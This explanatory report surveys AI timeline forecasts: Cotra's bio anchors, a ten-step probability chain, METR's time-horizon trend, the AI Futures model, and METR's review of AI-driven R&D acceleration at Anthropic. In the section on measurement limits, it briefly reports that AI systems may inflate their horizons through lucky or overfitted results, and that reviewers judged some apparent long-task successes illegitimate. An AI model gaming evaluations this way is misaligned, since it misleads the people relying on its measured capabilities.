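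Two years later, Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, reported that Cotra had moved her median about ten years earlier. Her probability by 2036 had risen from 15 to 35 percent, and she now gave about 15 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2050. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) explains the change and shows how many adjustable parts the calculation had.

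Her first reason was that she now thought a system that automated most AI research would be enough, whereas she had previously imagined one that could do almost all remote work, especially science. If people would need ten years to get from there to an AI scientist, automated researchers that made the field ten times faster would need one year. Such a system also would not have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, so she expected its training tasks to be shorter and cheaper. She gave more weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to about brain size would be enough.

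Cotra also found that her starting figure for operations per dollar was nearly ten times too low, an error equal to about eight years of improvement at the rate she assumed. One reason she didn't move her estimate further was that language models had led to surprisingly few useful commercial products by then, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

One reader pointed out that Cotra's new forecast put 3.75 percentage points of probability on transformative AI arriving in each year from 2036 to 2040, but only one point on each year of the following decade. Cotra replied that this was not necessarily a mistake. Spending on training was growing quickly from a low level and could not keep growing that fast forever, so the yearly chance would fall if the boom ended without transformative AI. The reader agreed, but said such a sudden drop required her to be quite sure that the boom would end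 around 2040. Cotra also admitted that she might be changing her forecast too slowly in order to protect her reputation, and that most of her friends expected AI soon.

Alexander re-examined the original report in February 2026 to find out why its median looked about twenty years too late. He concluded that it had been close on spending and hardware prices but had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual improvement had been about 200 percent. The image-recognition study had measured an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the gains, while progress at the frontier was much faster. Effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 that Cotra's assumptions implied.

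Such errors compound. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude (a factor of a trillion) takes about 22 years at a constant growth rate of 3.6 times a year, but about 12 years at 10.7 times a year. In 2023, Davidson published a model that also accounted for AI's contribution to its own development and gave a median of 2043. When John Crox reran it with Epoch AI's figures in 2025, the median moved to 2030.

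Alexander finds this encouraging because he thinks correcting one or two inputs would have produced a remarkably good forecast. But AGI has not arrived, so a median of 2030 matches only what other people now expect, not a known outcome. Anyone correcting the inputs also knows roughly which answer would seem sensible, which could influence the corrections.

Critics had identified several of these weaknesses. Yudkowsky distrusted the comparisons with biology and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, although Alexander thinks no shift that large has occurred. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, though elaborate, depended on one or two inputs, mainly the continued fall in hardware prices. He also noted how little work had gone into the estimate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra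 had used single values for such inputs instead of ranges, which made the result too confident. This may explain why her report gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

The dispute over the anchors themselves is harder to settle. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the computation needed for AGI was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong, and notes that Kokotajlo replaced her anchors with his own estimates. Alexander replies in effect that the anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized system that learns from tasks lasting hours or days would barely change the dates. Both claims are premature, because nobody will know how much computation AGI takes until someone trains it.

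Developers can now measure what a model does, so they have little reason to infer it from the size of a brain. Cotra's accounting of money, chips and algorithms remains valuable, especially for the 2030s, because capability trends depend on those inputs and anyone extending the trends to 2040 must judge whether spending can keep growing. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test forecasting models like Cotra's as rigorously as they test climate models. A routine test of how much each input changes the forecast might have exposed the problem with algorithms in 2020.

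### Chains of required steps

Christiano multiplied two conditional probabilities in his 2023 interview, while Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied ten in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had won money in the 2022 existential-risk tournament. Open Philanthropy's contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and cheaply learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and to require large-scale deployment by 2043. The contest judges' own probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45 percent.

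| Step by 2043 | Chance, given the other steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| AI costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
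| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that almost any ten probabilities multiplied together will give a small number. Ten steps at 80 percent each, for example, come to 11 percent. They consider whether this might mislead because the steps are correlated, so that success at one makes success at the others more likely, or because there are ways around some of them.

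Multiplying the probabilities of the ten steps is valid even if the steps are correlated, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps happening. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they estimated such conditional probabilities. They assumed, for instance, that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories much faster than ours does. They also thought success would make some steps harder, because governments would regulate more and rivals might go to war.

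Their answer is mathematically correct, but their estimates should also look like conditional probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI requires five technical steps. Each has a 90 percent chance of success if we live in an easy world and a 10 percent chance if we live in a hard one. If the two worlds are equally likely, each step alone has a 50 percent chance. Multiplying those five chances gives 3 percent, but the true chance that all five succeed is 30 percent. The correct conditional probabilities are 50, 82, 89, 90 and 90 percent, because each success makes the easy world more likely. The five technical estimates in the table are 60, 40, 16, 60 and 46 percent and do not rise in this way. Some steps may be harder than others, but the pattern suggests that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave too little weight to a common cause.

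Davidson had tested a related idea in 2021 by splitting AGI into independent tasks while keeping the chance of completing all of them within a century the same. His estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 percent for a single task to 5.4 percent for two and 6.9 percent for a hundred. Dividing a goal into parts does not by itself lower the estimate, which falls when a forecaster gives each part a modest probability and assumes most of them remain undone.

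Some steps also have ways around them. AI may not have to learn faster than people, since a company could train one system slowly and then copy it a million times. If there were a 50 percent chance that this would work when faster learning failed, the estimate for that step would rise from 40 percent to 70 percent (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5). The risk from derailments also depends on timing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based the risk of a depression on a period of twenty years, but if companies deploy AGI in 2033, a depression in 2038 would come too late to prevent it.

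Their lowest factor, the 16 percent for cost, rests largely on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Davidson used a median of 10¹⁵, from a report by his colleague Joe Carlsmith. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put current hardware about five orders of magnitude behind the brain in cost, and Davidson's lower figure would roughly close that gap. Raising this factor to 80 percent would raise the product to only 2 percent, so no single disagreement overturns their conclusion.

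Raising several of the estimates together can change the result substantially. With 90 percent for the algorithms, 70 for learning, 80 for cost, 80 for robots and 70 for chips and power, and the derailment risks unchanged, the product is 11 percent. If an early arrival also halves the risk of each derailment, the product is 18 percent, about 45 times the original. These inputs are illustrative, but none of them is extreme, so an estimate of under 1 percent was far too confident, even for such a demanding definition.

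A list of steps is still a good way to find out where two people disagree, and this one includes steps that most measurements of AI miss. Tests of programming ability don't show whether companies can build enough robots and power stations, or whether governments will let them. TED-AI could arrive without cheap robots, because it only has to do cognitive work. But an economy that doubles in a year or two would almost certainly need them, and there are four years left to build them before the end of 2030.

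## Extrapolating measured AI capabilities

Forecasts based on base rates and brain comparisons take little account of what AI systems can already do. Since 2025, forecasters have been able to extrapolate from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. It has grown from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about a work week for the best systems of autumn 2026.

Extending the trend gives dates for automated programming from 2027 to the mid-2030s. Most of the spread comes from two choices that the data don't settle: how fast the horizon will keep doubling, and how long a task an AI must master before it can replace a company's programmers.

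### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026. A program scores each attempt, so every task needs a clear criterion for success.

To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt it as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's "human time" is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR had no valid timings for 29 percent of the tasks,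 often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

The AI then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. *α* reflects how capable the AI is, and *β* reflects how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which they are four to one.

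In early 2026, METR estimated that the best public systems succeeded 50 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about 12 hours and 80 percent of the time on tasks that take about 1.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The odds of success fall from four to one to even over the three doublings in task length from 1.5 to 12 hours, so each doubling cuts the odds by about 37 percent. If the same curve held for very short tasks, such a system would reach 99 percent success only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. METR doesn't publish task lengths for 99 percent success because measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

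A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the AI's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

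The next table shows how the 50 percent horizon has grown. The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the GPT-6 Astra figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news report on METR's November update.

| System | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
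|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | – |

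GPT-5's horizon here is longer than 2 hours 17 minutes because METR re-estimated it with the larger set of tasks. The new tasks also changed the trend:

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the enlarged task set, GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by a third or more while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, so the trend between them steepened. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Changing the tasks therefore changed the measured pace by about a fifth, although the AI systems were largely the same. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, in the November update.

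### From a trend to a date

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster picks a target horizon and counts the doublings needed to reach it. If the current horizon is *h*, the target is *H* and each doubling takes *d* months, the wait is:

*d* × log₂(*H* / *h*) months

If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, a four-week task (160 hours) was two doublings away, a task of one work year (2,000 hours) was 5.6 away, and a task of a hundred work years was 12.3 away. The table uses METR's latest doubling time and its doubling times for the periods since 2023 and since 2019.

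| Target for 50% success | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | June 2027 | August 2027 | January 2028 |
| One year | July 2028 | November 2028 | March 2030 |
| A hundred years | July 2030 | April 2031 | January 2034 |

Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent would push every date back. The 80 percent horizon has been roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, so it would need another 2 to 3.3 doublings to reach the same length, which would take 7 to 12 months at the fastest pace.

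Forecasters disagree far more about the target than about the doubling time. Kokotajlo, for example, changed his standard for an Automated Coder from three-year tasks to one-year tasks. In December 2025 he was unsure whether a one-month horizon at 80 percent success would be enough or whether a hundred-year horizon would be needed. By August 2026 his group doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

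That doubt comes from an argument about what the horizon means. On the most natural reading, an AI with a one-year horizon beats people at shorter tasks and loses to them at much longer ones. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Kokotajlo therefore prefers a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

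If the horizon's next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 3.6 / 0.1, or 36 months. The horizon would pass one year in March 2028 and become infinite in November 2029. The 10 percent figure is illustrative. At 5 percent, the horizon would become infinite in November 2032.

In March 2025, with six years of data, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. This is evidence against a strongly superexponential trend up to then, but it doesn't rule out a mild one that appears only at longer horizons. The trend has become steeper since 2024, as Kokotajlo's view would suggest, but he thought the more likely explanation was that companies had begun to spend far more on reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and receives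 rewards for success. They could not keep increasing that spending so quickly once it made up most of their training budget.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, makes the same argument. It estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is almost exactly tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

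In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her median in case the faster pace was real. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and by November GPT-6 Astra was near the upper end of her range.

### How much the limits of the measurement matter

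Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. In the January set, 31 tasks took people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *How to game the METR plot* argues that an AI's horizon can rise sharply if the AI gets a few of the longest tasks right through luck or overfitting. Metavert also reports that METR's reviewers judged as illegitimate at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

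Because there are so few long tasks, small changes to the statistical model affect the horizon estimates more. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had overstated the 50 percent horizons of recent systems, which shortened some of them by up to 20 percent. But an error of this size has little effect on forecasts, because a 20 percent cut is a third of a doubling, or about five weeks of progress at the latest pace.

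ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion by allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. ErnestScribbler could not test from the data whether METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons have grown faster than the published trend.

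Nguyen and Fithian question the scale itself. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. An AI that goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes part of the rise between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less impressive than it looks, but doesn't affect the more recent growth, which took place on the steeper part of the scale.

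A larger difficulty is that test tasks differ from real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times don't know the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than what an experienced one could. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

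Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimated METR horizons for the same systems from their scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. At 80 percent success, those estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's.

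A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If AI improves at real work as fast as it does on METR's tests, a gap of that size adds 18 months to a forecast at the current pace, and nearly three years at the pace since 2019. Naam thinks the delay would be longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October. But four months of data from one company can't establish a growth rate, and staff may give an AI harder work as it improves. Naam also responds to objections that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published less detail, may be far ahead. Even so, his comparison is a better reason to expect later dates than any of the statistical corrections.

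Other tests support his view of the size of the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading systems met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on real tasks from its own work. METR has begun to test such work too, and its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, AI systems had to design new evaluations for METR, and its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

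These results matter for a singularity because choosing research questions resembles designing an evaluation more than fixing a program. A horizon trend on tasks that a computer can score is much stronger evidence about automated coding than about the steps after it.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project tried to include those later steps in its December 2025 model. The model starts with METR's trend but extends it in line with growth in effective compute, so the predicted progress can speed up or slow down with the inputs to AI research. The model has three stages.

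The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, a system that is as productive on its own as a company's human programmers are without AI, while using no more than 5 percent of the company's computing power. The forecaster chooses the horizon such a system needs, and the model calculates when there will be enough effective compute to reach it. Effective compute grows more slowly if companies run short of chips, money, energy or researchers, and faster as AI does more of the research.

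In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated coding helps companies run experiments faster, but the supply of chips soon becomes the limit, and better taste gets more out of each experiment. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The stage's length depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic and how fast it improves after that.

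The last stage is the feedback loop, which speeds up if AI's taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With Lifland's median inputs, taste improves too slowly for this, and if nothing else improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations. In the rest, AI can still reach superintelligence, but more slowly and with the help of additional chips.

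AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the model's inputs have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's horizons are measurements. The past growth of computing power and the speed at which AI has passed through the human range on other skills have been measured more roughly. AI Futures Project used that speed to estimate how fast taste improves. The horizon needed for an Automated Coder and the extent to which doublings get easier are judgments, and the projected growth of chips and staff also depends on judgment.

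These judgments greatly affect the forecast. When Kokotajlo replaced his superexponential trend with an exponential one and kept his other inputs, the model's date for an Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed that the horizon doubles about every four months, the date became 2030. Neither change required new evidence about AI, so the model is more useful for working out what a set of beliefs implies than for deciding which set is right.

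METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that one of its researchers had published a simplified version of the model. The simpler version is easier to criticise, but its inputs are still uncertain.

### What was wrong with the AI 2027 model

The December model replaced the one behind *AI 2027*. With median inputs, the older model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the time horizon grew superexponentially and in September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The new model predicted one in December 2031.

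Readers challenged the superexponential version within months. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 80 percent horizon at 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. In a discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one reader called this strong evidence against the superexponential line, which projected four hours by the end of that year. The objection was correct, since the best public systems still had 80 percent horizons of about an hour and a half in early 2026. It applied less to the exponential version, and recent systems did better on the 50 percent horizon.

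The group conceded part of this when it explained why its dates had moved by five years:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mainly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Research limited by chips for experiments as well as by labour | 1 year |

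More than half of the first year's delay came from slow growth in the 80 percent horizon. The two-year delay came from faults in the old model that could have been found without new data. One was that it left out diminishing returns. The group had unknowingly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever, although each improvement should be harder to find than the last.

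The old model's other fault was in how it filled in the years between the AI of 2025 and a superhuman coder. It overestimated AI's early effect on research, which made the next systems arrive sooner and increased the effect again. About half of this error came from a bug in the code, and half from an interpolation method that the group now considers too optimistic.

Lifland had put his own median later than the model's in case it contained mistakes. He took the result as a reason to keep adding time for unknown errors, though less than before, because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. The episode supports him, since all the major corrections in the table moved the date in the same direction and a forecaster who trusted the original model could not have foreseen them.

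### Programmers' uplift

By August 2026 the group itself considered the weaknesses of the time horizon to be huge, and it added two other ways of estimating how capable an Automated Coder must be. Its favourite uses programmers' uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method follows the growth of uplift minus one, which is the part AI adds. The wait for an Automated Coder is:

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)) months

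Here *u* is the present uplift, *U* is the uplift corresponding to an Automated Coder, and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's inputs (*u* = 2, *U* = 20, *d* = 5) give a wait of 21 months from August 2026, which puts his date at May 2028.

His starting value of 2 is a compromise between conflicting measurements. A METR study updated in February 2026 found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey. Their estimate is probably too high, since earlier work by METR had found that people systematically overestimate how much AI helps them. Greenblatt privately estimated an uplift of 1.7 for all the labour in AI research, and AI probably speeds up coding more than any other part of that labour.

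| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift of an Automated Coder | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | June 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

The target of 32 comes from the median case of the full AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo lowered it because AI can complete some coding work even when it is less efficient than people. Changing the target moves the predicted date by only a few months, which is this method's main advantage over extrapolating the time horizon, where plausible targets range from a month to a century.

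The doubling time is harder to defend. Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to about three and a half months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo uses five months to allow for still slower growth.

If staff always overstate AI's contribution by the same factor, that factor cancels out and the measured growth rate is still correct. But if staff become more enthusiastic as the tools improve, some of the measured growth reflects their enthusiasm rather than AI's contribution. Repeated controlled studies could show whether this is happening. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wished for one every six months, but there is still no such series.

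The link between an uplift of 20 and an Automated Coder is also uncertain. Suppose AI could do 95 percent of a programmer's work instantly and none of the other 5 percent. The programmer would work 20 times as fast, but the company would still need programmers. The full model deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually do every coding task. It also has uplift minus one double faster as AI automates more of the work, which is one reason Kokotajlo's final median, November 2027, is earlier than the date from his simple calculation.

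### Company revenue

The other new method uses revenue as a measure of capability, on the theory that customers pay more for AI that can do more. The group had tried a crude version in December 2025, when leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group admitted that this extrapolation was somewhat silly, since every earlier technology industry stopped growing so fast long before that point.

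The August version relates the revenue of the leading AI company to its systems' scores on Epoch AI's index. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points, and scores were rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, and the model converts that revenue into a score.

Nobody has a good way of choosing that revenue target. If revenue grows tenfold a year, a target that is ten times too low makes the forecast a year too early. Kokotajlo expected growth to slow soon to between five- and sevenfold a year, and at those rates the same mistake makes the forecast 14 to 17 months too early. Revenue can also rise because a company uses more of its chips to serve customers or charges them more. And a company that keeps its best system for its own research could automate coding without earning any revenue from that system.

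The agreement between the three methods, which made Kokotajlo more confident, is weaker evidence than it seems. Each method only sets how capable an Automated Coder has to be. The same model, with the same assumptions about chips, staff and the effect of AI on research, then estimates when AI will reach that level. If those assumptions are wrong, all three dates will be wrong.

### Why the latest dates are so late

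*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts Lifland's 90th percentile for an Automated Coder at October 2070, more than forty years after his median, and Kokotajlo's at April 2030, less than three years after his median.

Part of the reason is that AI companies can't keep increasing their spending at the present rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that effective compute grows tenfold a year until the end of 2029 and by 50% a year after that. If an Automated Coder needs a thousand times the effective compute of late 2026, it arrives at the end of 2029. If it needs a million times as much, each of the last three tenfold increases takes almost six years, and it arrives around 2047. Doubling the number of tenfold increases needed, from three to six, makes the wait nearly seven times as long.

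The rest of Lifland's tail comes from his doubts about the model and the supply of training data. Halstead thought the trend in uplift might slow if AI systems became technically skilled faster than they became honest and careful, because programmers would still have to check their work. He cut the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90 percent to 80 percent. To be consistent, his probability for 2040 must be at least 80 percent.

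Kokotajlo's short tail requires much more trust in the trend. His 90th percentile is April 2030, which leaves only a 10 percent chance of a later arrival for any reason, including a flaw shared by all three methods. That seems too low given the faults in the *AI 2027* model. His median is easier to defend, and it fits the group's joint November forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is to extend a trend for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's data begin in 2019, so by that rule they support forecasts to about 2033. The faster pace began only in about 2024, so it supports forecasts to about 2029.

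## Evidence from inside AI companies in 2026

The time-horizon trend is based mostly on AI systems that companies have released. Companies also use stronger, unreleased systems for their own research, so any acceleration would probably appear in those systems first. In November 2026, METR published a study of whether progress was accelerating at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

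Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027. Critics have since questioned whether AI caused most of the acceleration, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence that could settle the question.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic withheld

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly for data analysis. Lorica points out in *AI Is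 Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. The full report might therefore persuade more readers, but it would not settle how much AI has accelerated R&D at Anthropic.

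The public and private versions of an earlier Anthropic document, its August risk report, also differed. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

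The factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra explains, Anthropic crosses it when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

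### How METR measured the pace

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since then.

| Calculation | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
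| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier pace, making almost two years of progress in one. The confidence interval accounts for statistical noise in the main analysis, but not for the possibility that METR chose the wrong analysis. One of the alternative analyses gives 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration. People who saw the redacted evidence may have good reasons to dismiss that result, but other readers can't check those reasons.

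METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its own scores the better guide. The other companies may also have actually sped up less.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos and no other change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. Whether progress jumped once or sped up for good matters a great deal for forecasts. If a SAR was four years away at the old pace, a single jump worth six months of progress would leave three and a half years to wait, while a lasting doubling of the pace would leave two.

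METR's time horizon provides a rough check from outside the company. If overall AI progress had become twice as fast, the horizon's doubling time should have fallen by about half. The doubling time was 4.3 months for the period since 2023 and 3.6 months in the November update, a much smaller change. The comparison is weak because the periods overlap and METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest systems. Still, the public data alone do not yet show that the pace has doubled.

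METR's conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks, those with a clear standard of success. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) made a broader claim, describing the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A SAR would also have to do well at work that is hard to score.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

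METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are among the redactions. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks causes other than AI played a part in late 2025. Anthropic credited human researchers with the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview.

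The public evidence about AI's contribution is much weaker. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It adds that this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must still have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

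Anthropic has also polled its staff informally on Slack, and they reported that AI made them 12 times as fast by October. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed a more formal Anthropic survey in May, it found that even this provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

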